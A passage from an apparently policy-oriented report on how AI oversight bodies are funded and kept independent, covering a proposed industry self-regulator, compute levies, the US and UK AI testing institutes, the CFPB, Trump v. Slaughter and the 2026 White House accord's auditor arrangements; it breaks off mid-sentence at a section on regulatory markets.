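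Hassabis's proposal drew unusually broad support. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Some companies probably support it because they recognise the danger, and others because they expect a body they pay for to be less burdensome than the alternatives.

### Thomas's design

Thomas, a lawyer who first proposed an AI self-regulator in April, has the most developed plan. Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. The supervisor would update this threshold, because existing members might otherwise set it to burden or exclude their rivals.

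The supervisor would be a new regulator within the Commerce Department, built around part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre. It would approve the self-regulator's budget and rules. It could also ask the self-regulator for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas borrows the request power from FERC, which can order NERC to propose a standard but has no good remedy if the proposal is weak, and the rule-writing power from the SEC.

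Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors instead of each appointing one, which makes it harder for a single company to treat a seat as its own. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years. Only the board could remove a governor, which matters to Thomas because the president can now dismiss the leaders of formerly independent agencies.

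Thomas also wants the industry to respect the independent governors, so each candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones. This would let the companies veto any candidate for the independent majority that is meant to control them. They could not appoint an ally without the independent governors' agreement, but they could block anyone with a reputation for being difficult. After several rounds of appointments, the independent governors might be qualified but not very assertive. Thomas could reduce this risk by letting the independent governors fill a seat on their own after the industry had rejected two or three candidates.

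### Would a federal agency be better?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency to a self-regulator. But Anthropic is working with OpenAI and Google on an industry standards body, so he may see a use for both. An agency would have no industry governors to help choose its leaders, and Congress would not have to worry about giving public power to a private organisation.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency the same advantages as a self-regulator, such as industry funding, high pay and technical experts from companies, but argues that it never has. A skilled AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

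He is probably right about the salaries but overstates the rest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, already runs on fees and sets its own pay scales, and a levy on AI companies could support an agency in the same way. The pay gap would remain a serious problem, because an agency that can't hire people who understand the models would have to trust the developers' account of them.

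### Who would pay under a compute charge

Thomas proposes that Congress impose an assessment on companies that provide computing power, rather than on AI developers. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate as a percentage of spending on computing. Electricity suppliers similarly pay NERC's charge and recover it from consumers, so no power station has much influence over the total.

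This would weaken a single developer's position. Suppose, for example, that the self-regulator needs $200 million a year and there are five developers.

| | Equal charge on five developers | Charge of 0.05 per cent on $400 billion of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the money | Five developers, $40 million each | All computing providers |
| Cost to a developer that buys 5 per cent of the computing | $40 million | $10 million, through higher prices |
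| Loss to the body if that developer closes | 20 per cent of its income, unless the others pay more | At most 5 per cent, and less if other customers use the spare capacity |

The developer in this example has no invoice to dispute or payment to delay. It can still lobby Congress for a lower rate, but it would gain little because most of the saving would go to other customers. Foreign companies and businesses that run open models on American computers would also contribute, despite having no vote.

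The weakness of this plan is that the providers have their own interests in AI development. Google develops some of the most capable models and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon develops models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Microsoft develops models and holds a large stake in OpenAI. If these three companies sold 70 per cent of the computing in the example, they would provide $140 million of the regulator's $200 million. The charge would have moved most of the payments from five developers to three companies that own all or part of several of them.

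They could not legally withhold the money, which is a real improvement on Meta's position with its Oversight Board. But they would gain the most from persuading Congress or the supervisor to set the rate near the minimum. Google might also vote in elections for industry governors while investing in another company that votes and selling computing to several more. Thomas expects companies with shared ownership to vote as blocs and relies on the independent governors to outvote them. This is one more reason to worry about the industry's veto over the appointment of those governors.

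If the charge applied only to sales of computing, Google could avoid much of it by training models on its own chips in its own data centres, while a developer that rented its computers would pay in full. To prevent this, Congress would have to charge for internal use as well, perhaps at a set rate for each hour a chip is used, and officials would need to verify the companies' records.

The minimum rate would help against a hostile supervisor. If the law set limits of 0.025 and 0.1 per cent, the supervisor in this example could not cut the budget below $100 million. The PCAOB has no such protection. But because the minimum is a percentage of spending on computing, it would fall to $50 million if that spending halved, as could happen in a market crash. A minimum in dollars, adjusted for inflation, would protect the body better in a downturn, but the industry would pay proportionately more when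 it could least afford to.

### Should industry money pay for safety standards at all?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that an industry-funded self-regulator would not be independent. Two of them are former senior AI officials, at the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that pay for their own ratings. They also doubt that a public majority on the board is enough, because of what they call "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time until the board as a whole cares less about the public.

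Their alternative is to separate three jobs and pay for them differently:

- Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, for instance through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks.
- Institutions with a record of public-interest work would test the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the research organisation RAND, which can handle classified material, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

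This division makes sense because companies have less opportunity to serve their own interests by funding a shared testing tool than by helping to fund the work of defining "safe". A developer can't easily make a shared tool favour one model, especially if rivals use it too, but it could save far more than its contribution by getting a single safety threshold moved.

Neutral money is hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues want the standards to be free of influence from any money an AI company generated. Taken literally, that could rule out a compulsory levy and even some ordinary tax revenue. Many of the philanthropies that support AI safety work also owe their wealth to technology companies. A less strict rule would only bar AI companies from deciding whether the money arrives, how much there is or who receives it. This would be easier to follow and would deal with most of the danger. A levy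 could satisfy this rule, unlike a donation from the same company.

The comparison with credit ratings is also weaker for a compulsory self-regulator than for a market of evaluators. AI developers could not switch to a rival body, as bond issuers can, so they would influence the regulator through their board seats and lobbying.

### Tying money to model access

Nguyen and colleagues also want every agreement with a frontier developer to combine a multi-year funding commitment with access to the developer's models, including those it uses only internally. Without such an agreement, evaluators depend on each company's discretion and must renegotiate access for each release.

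Pairing the funding and access commitments would make it harder for a developer to withdraw either one quietly. Suppose a developer promises $10 million a year for five years, but in the third year it refuses to let evaluators examine an internal model while continuing to pay. If the two commitments were separate, it could present the refusal as a technical disagreement and still advertise its support for independent testing. If they were paired, the refusal would clearly breach the whole agreement, and the evaluators could announce the breach.

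The drawback is that a developer determined to leave would withdraw both its money and its models. A contract could discourage this by requiring the developer to place all five years' funding with a trustee at the start and forfeit it if it denied access. The body would then keep its funding but still couldn't examine the model. Only a law making access a condition of selling or operating the model could properly solve that problem. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal is therefore most useful in the voluntary phase that Hassabis describes, when no such law would exist.

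### Objections from opposite directions

Some critics fear that a self-regulator would have too much freedom from government. Graham Steele (2026) argues that such bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published his piece, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, in September.

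Financial history supports his argument. NASD was supposed to police the dealers on Nasdaq but came under their influence, and a government agency, the SEC, had to uncover this and impose a remedy. Without the SEC, NASD's members would have had little reason to fix the problem themselves. The supervisor Thomas proposes could play the same role, since it could enforce the rules directly and punish the self-regulator for neglecting its duties. But it might not do so, and Steele's argument is a reason not to assume that a supervisor will use the powers it has on paper.

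Kevin Frazier worries that a self-regulator for AI would not stay private for long. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, he describes how the SEC gradually took control of the private regulators it supervised. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to keep its power in reserve and hoped never to use it. By 1975 Congress had given the SEC much more power to approve, change and replace private regulators' rules.

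The Constitution also limits how independent a private regulator can be from government. Congress can let private bodies assist a regulator, but it can't give them coercive power over companies without a public official who has the final word. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that blocked a model's release could cost a company billions of dollars, so courts would probably demand at least as much supervision. Frazier sees a dilemma, because more supervision brings the delays and political control that a private regulator was supposed to avoid.

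Frazier writes that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models, in the abstract of a longer paper reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He proposes several small private evaluators, each under an agency that knows the subject. One for biological risks might answer to the health department, and one for hacking to the federal cybersecurity agency. The evaluators would test and audit, while decisions to punish a company or block a model would stay with the government or need its prompt review.

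This would limit the damage if one evaluator became too friendly with the industry. But if evaluators compete and rely on fees from the companies they test, a developer may look for the most lenient one, much as American banks have sometimes changed charters to get a different supervisor. Compulsory membership in a single body avoids this problem. Frazier recognises the danger and suggests minimum federal standards, comparisons of evaluators' performance and audits of one evaluator by another. He says little about funding, but his plan would be safer if evaluators were paid from a common levy instead of charging clients directly.

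Conservatives disagree about industry self-regulators. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published an argument for abolishing them, calling them unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong to government. A year later, the Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supported one for AI, arguing that the technology moves much faster than ordinary federal rulemaking.

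### The executive order stalled

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. The order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cited two people who had seen a draft.

An order could not have created the kind of body Thomas describes, because only Congress can compel companies to join, impose a charge on computing providers and give private rules the force of law. Thomas suggests that the president could begin by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the resulting standards. This would give developers a commercial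 reason to take part, but a company with few federal contracts could still refuse to pay.

The White House has since turned to voluntary commitments, signing an accord with AI companies in September. As of early December 2026, no American law requires an AI developer to join or fund a national self-regulator, so the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on would depend on their consent.

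The Long-Term Stock Exchange is trying a smaller version of the idea. It has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that would require an independent examination every year and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to a press release in Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). American stock exchanges are already self-regulators under the SEC's supervision, so this route needs no new law. But the standards would bind only companies that list on that exchange, and a developer that disliked the examinations could list on another.

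## Does public money protect a body from companies and from governments?

An AI company can't resign from a taxpayer-funded body, but politicians can cut the body's budget, rewrite its mandate or replace its leaders. Governments have done all three to technology and consumer bodies, and in the most recent American cases the change of leaders did more damage than any budget cut.

### Three ways to provide public money

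Most public bodies receive an annual appropriation. In the United States, the president proposes a budget and Congress decides how much to provide. A request passes through several stages before Congress votes, and officials or legislators at any stage can shrink a small programme they dislike. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes these stages for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST sends its request to the department, the department sends its own to the White House budget office, and the president sends the result to Congress. Each chamber then prepares a version, and the two settle their differences.

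Congress can also protect an agency from the president. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, President Trump proposed an average cut of 18 per cent to the agencies in the bill that funds NIST. But Congress kept their total funding flat, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and barred agencies from cutting listed programmes without its committees' approval. It passed the bill more than three months into the fiscal year, after a record government shutdown.

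A president can try to withhold money that Congress has provided. A 1974 law restricts this, but in August 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer.

In Britain, the Treasury agrees spending limits with each department for several years at a time. Its 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29. Parliament still votes every year but rarely changes the sums, so a manager can offer a researcher a three-year job with some confidence. But the limits cover whole departments, so ministers can move money from one programme to another. A new government can also reopen the whole agreement.

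A legislature can also give a body a permanent source of income outside the annual budget. The EU's platform fees work this way, and so does the money that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) draws from the central bank.

| Arrangement | Example | Who sets the amount | How someone can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | US AI testing centre | Congress, after the president's proposal | Congress votes for less, or the administration declines to spend it |
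| Multi-year settlement | UK AI Security Institute | The Treasury and the parent department | Ministers move the money or reopen the settlement |
| Income outside the annual budget | CFPB | The director, up to a legal cap | Congress changes the law, or the director asks for less |

### The American testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mandate. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. It would also guard against "burdensome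 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

That last task conflicts with testing, because staff who have to defend American companies abroad may hesitate to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use against one of them. Public funding did not prevent this change, since the companies did not have to pay anything for it.

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order.

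The centre has very little money. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided at most $10 million for it and, in the same passage, at least $55 million for NIST's wider AI research. NIST's budget office puts the centre's current funding slightly higher, at $11 million. If a skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates in his plan for a self-regulator, $10 million would pay for about ten of them and leave nothing for computing.

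Few people in Washington defend that figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* reports that the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $28 million for fiscal 2027, although it wanted to cut the Commerce Department's overall budget by 12.4 per cent. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money.

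In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law. The bill would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre within 60 days of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

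An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. Temporary funding for the government runs out on 11 December 2026, and legislators have not settled the amounts for fiscal 2027, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### The centre lost its leaders and stopped publishing

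Besides its money problems, the centre lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired Collin Burns in April and dismissed him within days. Sources told The Washington Post that officials had forced him out because of his earlier work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute (recounted in a Ukrainian article, Sizov, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

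The centre also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials described a similar, informal arrangement to the Associated Press, in an article ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

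Critics quoted there fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because a larger budget would not give the staff more freedom to publish. No public evidence so far shows that the White House changed a particular result or that a company asked for silence. But until Congress passes Obernolte's bill, the centre exists at the commerce secretary's discretion, and legislators have few ways to compel an explanation of why the reports stopped.

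Public money doesn't guarantee access to models either. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provided versions with weakened safeguards or none, which is unusually good access, but that access depends on voluntary agreements. That month the centre signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions. A developer that disliked the centre's conclusions could therefore harm it more by withholding its next model than by lobbying over its budget.

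### Britain's larger institute

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press estimates that the American centre has about one-eighth as much money, though the United States is home to most of the companies that both bodies test.

Ministers can still redirect the British institute easily. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's budget did not protect work on those subjects, and Parliament did not have to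 vote on the change.

Computer Weekly reported that in July 2026, after a change of prime minister, a minister told Parliament that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move could help the institute get attention from other departments. It also puts the staff who test AI models closer to the politicians who want AI companies to invest in Britain.

British testers also rely on voluntary access, which can be valuable. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that could examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A month earlier the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds had asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review, pointing out that pre-release testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised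 images (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). A bigger budget wouldn't have prevented those images, because the institute has no power to block a release.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

The UK institute also handles some money from the companies it tests. Its Alignment Project gives researchers grants of up to £1 million to study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In February 2026 the fund had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and others added smaller or undisclosed amounts. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

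The UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, along with Canadian and Australian government bodies, philanthropies and investors. Amazon's support includes computing credits that researchers can use only on its cloud service.

Three things separate OpenAI's money from the institute's testing. The grants pay outside researchers, not the staff who evaluate OpenAI's models. Taxpayers fund the institute itself, and its yearly budget is almost twelve times OpenAI's whole contribution. The project also provides no regular income that OpenAI could threaten to stop. The institute has closed applications and thought a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

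This arrangement is better than the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, where the companies' own association now manages the grants. But the institute runs both activities, so their separation depends on how it manages them. The deputy prime minister helped announce OpenAI's contribution as a success for the country. If testers later found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, their salaries would be safe, but publishing the fault would embarrass a partner that ministers had publicly praised.

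The gift might also influence which questions researchers study. Alignment research helps companies build more dependable products, so they have good commercial reasons to pay for it. They have much less reason to pay for research into, say, how regulators could detect a developer hiding test results. An institute that accepts company money can reduce both risks by publishing the terms of each contribution, keeping donors out of grant selection and using different managers for grants and testing.

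### Congress stopped paying for its own experts

In 1995, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, a respected advisory body, without repealing the law that created it. Congress had founded the office in 1972 to get technical advice that did not come from the president's agencies or from industry. The office had about 140 permanent staff, cost roughly $22 million a year, and produced about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear weapons to health care. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, drawn from both chambers.

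Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government. They wanted to begin with Congress's own spending, and the office was easy to cut because it had little support among voters. Critics also complained that its reports took too long, often more than a year, and that other bodies such as the National Academies could do the same work. Supporters replied that one study of computer purchases for the pension system had saved far more than the office cost.

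Political resentment probably contributed. In the 1980s the office had published reports sceptical of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, and some Republicans regarded it as a Democratic institution. But those reports were years old by 1995, and cutting the office, which took around 1 per cent of Congress's own budget, was a convenient symbolic saving. The public record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

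The House voted at one stage to keep a smaller version of the office, but the final budget did not fund it, and the office closed in September 1995. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could revive it by voting for money. Several attempts to do so have failed. The office's reports survive in online archives. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress and has many other duties, began doing technology assessments in 2002, seven years after the office closed, and set up a larger science team in 2019.

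### The Danish Board of Technology survived as a contractor

The closure of the Danish Board of Technology had less to do with party conflict. The board, founded in 1985, advised parliament and organised public debate about new technology. It became known abroad for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts over several days and then wrote a report. The board was thus a precursor of the permanent citizens' bodies that some people now propose for AI.

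In autumn 2011 a new centre-left government dropped the board's grant of about 10 million kroner (€1.3 million) a year from its 2012 budget, presenting this as a saving. Researchers in several countries protested, partly because the sum was so small. Nobody produced evidence that a particular report had caused the decision.

The staff turned the board into a non-profit foundation in 2012 to keep its work going, and it now operates as Democracy X. Its income comes from projects for clients such as the European Commission. It has probably gained some freedom from Danish ministers, but it can no longer use a general grant to fund a year's work on a neglected subject of its choice, because it first needs a client who wants that work done.

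### A regulator outside the annual budget

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to police lenders and other financial companies, and tried to protect it from the annual budget process. The bureau opened in 2011. Its director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" and requests it from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which must pay up to a cap. The law originally set the cap at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, which came to about $823 million in fiscal 2025.

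This protected the bureau unusually well from hostile legislators, who tried for years to bring its funding into the annual budget. They had to pass a law that changed its funding or abolished it, because they could not defund it by leaving it out of a spending bill, as Congress had done with the Office of Technology Assessment.

Payday lenders challenged the arrangement in court, arguing that Congress had given up its constitutional duty to control public spending. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation needs only to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. The Constitution does not require Congress to vote again each year. A future AI regulator could therefore lawfully be funded the same way.

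The arrangement's weak point was the director, whom the president has been able to dismiss for any reason since a 2020 Supreme Court decision. In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director. Vought told staff to stop most of their work and requested no money for the next quarter, arguing that the bureau's balance of about $712 million was more than enough. The bureau then dropped many of its lawsuits, including one against Capital One, a large bank. In April it tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but a federal judge intervened.

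A few months later, Congress reduced the cap from 12 per cent to 6.5. Republican senators had first tried to set it at zero, but the official who interprets the Senate's rules found that this did not qualify for the budget procedure they were using. Trump signed the reduction into law in July 2025. It lowered the maximum the bureau could request for the year by 46 per cent, from about $823 million to $446 million.

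In November 2025 the Justice Department went further and argued that there was nothing for the bureau to draw on. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department interpreted to mean profit, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses since 2022. The judge in the staffing case, Amy Berman Jackson, rejected this reading in December. In January 2026 Vought requested $145 million while maintaining that she was wrong.

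| Threat to the bureau | Who was behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that its funding was unconstitutional | Payday lenders | Failed in the Supreme Court, 2024 |
| Request for no new money | Acting director | Took effect, since the law lets the director decide how much to request |
| Lower cap | Congress and the president | Became law, with a 46 per cent cut |
| Claim that no earnings were available | Justice Department | Failed before a federal judge, December 2025 |
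| Dismissal of most staff | Acting director | A judge blocked it, an appeals panel sided with the administration, and the full appeals court agreed in December 2025 to rehear the case |

By early 2026 the bureau still had a legal source of money and most of the powers Congress had given it, but it was doing much less with them. The funding design had protected it reasonably well from outsiders. The industry's lawsuit failed, and legislators had to change the law openly to cut the budget. But the designers had assumed that whoever ran the bureau would want it to function, so the design offered no protection against a director who did not want the money.

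A stronger version could make the quarterly payment automatic, whether or not the director requests it. That would have blocked Vought's first move, but he could still have left the money unspent and told staff to stop working.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court has since given the president similar control over most of the agencies that Congress tried to make independent. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Under a 1914 law the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the administration accused Slaughter of none of these and told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities.

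On 29 June 2026 the court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such restrictions. The ruling could affect about two dozen agencies run by boards or commissions, according to *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies* (Schonfeld, 2026). The court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve (World Socialist Web Site, *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies*, 2026). The bureau's money therefore comes from an institution whose leaders have more protection from dismissal than the bureau's director does.

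Secure funding can't make up for this. Imagine an AI regulator with a guaranteed $100 million a year, whose five commissioners are about to publish evidence that a widely used model is dangerous. The president, who has just praised the model's developer, can't cut the regulator's funding but can dismiss three commissioners that afternoon and appoint replacements who want more research first. If that happens, the staff will remember it when they choose their next investigation, and they will know it could happen again at any time. Meta, by contrast, can dismiss a trustee of its Oversight Board without cause only during set periods.

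The ruling also indirectly weakens the independence of private overseers that answer to the SEC, such as the PCAOB and perhaps a future AI self-regulator. If the president can remove SEC commissioners at will, they have more reason to use their powers over these bodies as the president wishes, even if industry funds the bodies.

### The case for political control

Many people make a serious argument that elected politicians should control public bodies. Voters can remove a president or a legislator, but not a commissioner with a fixed term and a permanent income. If such a commissioner wastes money, pursues a private agenda or becomes too friendly with the industry, somebody has to be able to correct the mistake. The constitutional version is that executive power belongs to the president, who answers to the voters for how officials use it. An AI regulator would have to weigh economic growth,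 national security and public safety against each other, and it isn't obvious that experts should make those choices alone.

This argument works well for decisions that politicians make openly about how much to spend and on what. The Office of Technology Assessment belonged to Congress, and a newly elected majority was entitled to decide it didn't want the office, however unwise that was. The Danish government had the same right. Legislators who voted to lower the CFPB's cap did so on the record, and voters can hold it against them.

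That argument is a weaker defence of what happened at the CFPB in February 2025. Congress had created the bureau, assigned its duties and provided its money, and had not yet changed any of this when an unelected acting director suspended most of its work. The president's election gives the administration some authority to set priorities, but members of Congress had been elected too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a related objection in her dissent in Slaughter's case, arguing that neither the people nor Congress nor the Constitution had given the president such power.

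Democratic control also doesn't require keeping test results secret. Voters need to know what the government's testers found to judge its AI policy, including a president's decision to allow a model despite a worrying evaluation. Legislators could keep control of a testing body's budget and mandate while requiring it by law to publish its findings by a fixed date, with exceptions for dangerous technical details. A new director could still weaken the tests, but would have to break the law to suppress the results of a finished test.

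Congress could also place a testing body in the legislative branch, where the president can't dismiss the staff. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove that person. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions, so the body could test models and report on them but could not fine a company or block a release. It would also depend on Congress for its annual budget, as the Office of Technology Assessment did.

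## Who should pay the outside auditors of AI companies?

Few standing bodies will have enough money to examine every model themselves, so most will need outside auditors. A body might license the auditors, collect and distribute their pay, or rely on the findings of auditors whom developers hire.

The auditors' independence matters as much as the governance body's own. A regulator with a secure levy and a director who resists pressure could still clear a dangerous model if it relied on evidence from an auditor who was afraid of losing the developer as a client. Six American companies are about to hire auditors under an agreement that does little to prevent this conflict of interest.

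### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, pointed out. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

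- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

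Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already took some of the steps or had promised to.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors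 to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the committees may have no audit to discuss then.

Under the AI accord, each company chooses its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit. The reported terms don't stop it from switching auditors the following year. Since 2002, American law has required a committee of independent directors at each listed company to appoint, pay and oversee the financial auditor, and has barred the auditor from selling most kinds of consulting to the same company. The AI accord sends the auditor's reports to independent directors but doesn't make them responsible for choosing the auditor, so executives could choose who audits their own controls.

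The accord mentions only the board committee as a recipient of the audit reports. One stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they will have to rely on the company's account of an audit unless it publishes the report.

The companies also seem likely to write the January standards themselves, since the White House called the standards "internal" and the accord has the companies meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. An auditor who checks only whether controls work "as intended" could give a clean report to a company whose controls are weak but work as designed. Gadinis raised the same problem about California's new verifiers, asking what standard they were supposed to inspect against. He proposes that a board the industry doesn't control write the standard, and that auditors check whether each developer follows it.

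Auditors have criticised the accord too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gave examples of what a firm could do as a result: help design a developer's safety controls and then audit them, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that kept out less qualified competitors, but her examples are realistic. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them by doing poor work.

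The government could still fill these gaps. The task force has commissioned a report on subjects including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). But its 120-day window, which began in mid-October, ends in about mid-February, when the companies should already have their auditors.

### Other ways to pay

There are at least five alternatives, and each changes a different part of the relationship between developer and auditor.

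| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who can dismiss the auditor | Remaining reason to be lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | Keeping the client |
| Regulatory market | The developer | The developer, from licensed private regulators | The developer, by switching, or the government, by withdrawing the licence | Winning clients while doing just enough to keep the licence |
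| Verification organisations in current bills | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The developer or the licensing agency | Keeping clients, who may also want legal protection |
| Pooled fund | Developers together | The fund | The fund | Keeping developers willing to contribute |
| Assignment by a public body | Developers, through a levy or fixed fee, or taxpayers | The public body | The public body | Pleasing the government |
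| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The insurer, which the developer can leave | Selling more policies, and ignoring losses the policy doesn't cover |

### Regulatory markets

The oldest of these proposals for AI dates from 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments don't know enough about the technology to write detailed rules, while industry standards leave private groups to make choices about values that belong to the public. They want governments to decide the goals and private companies to work out how to achieve them:

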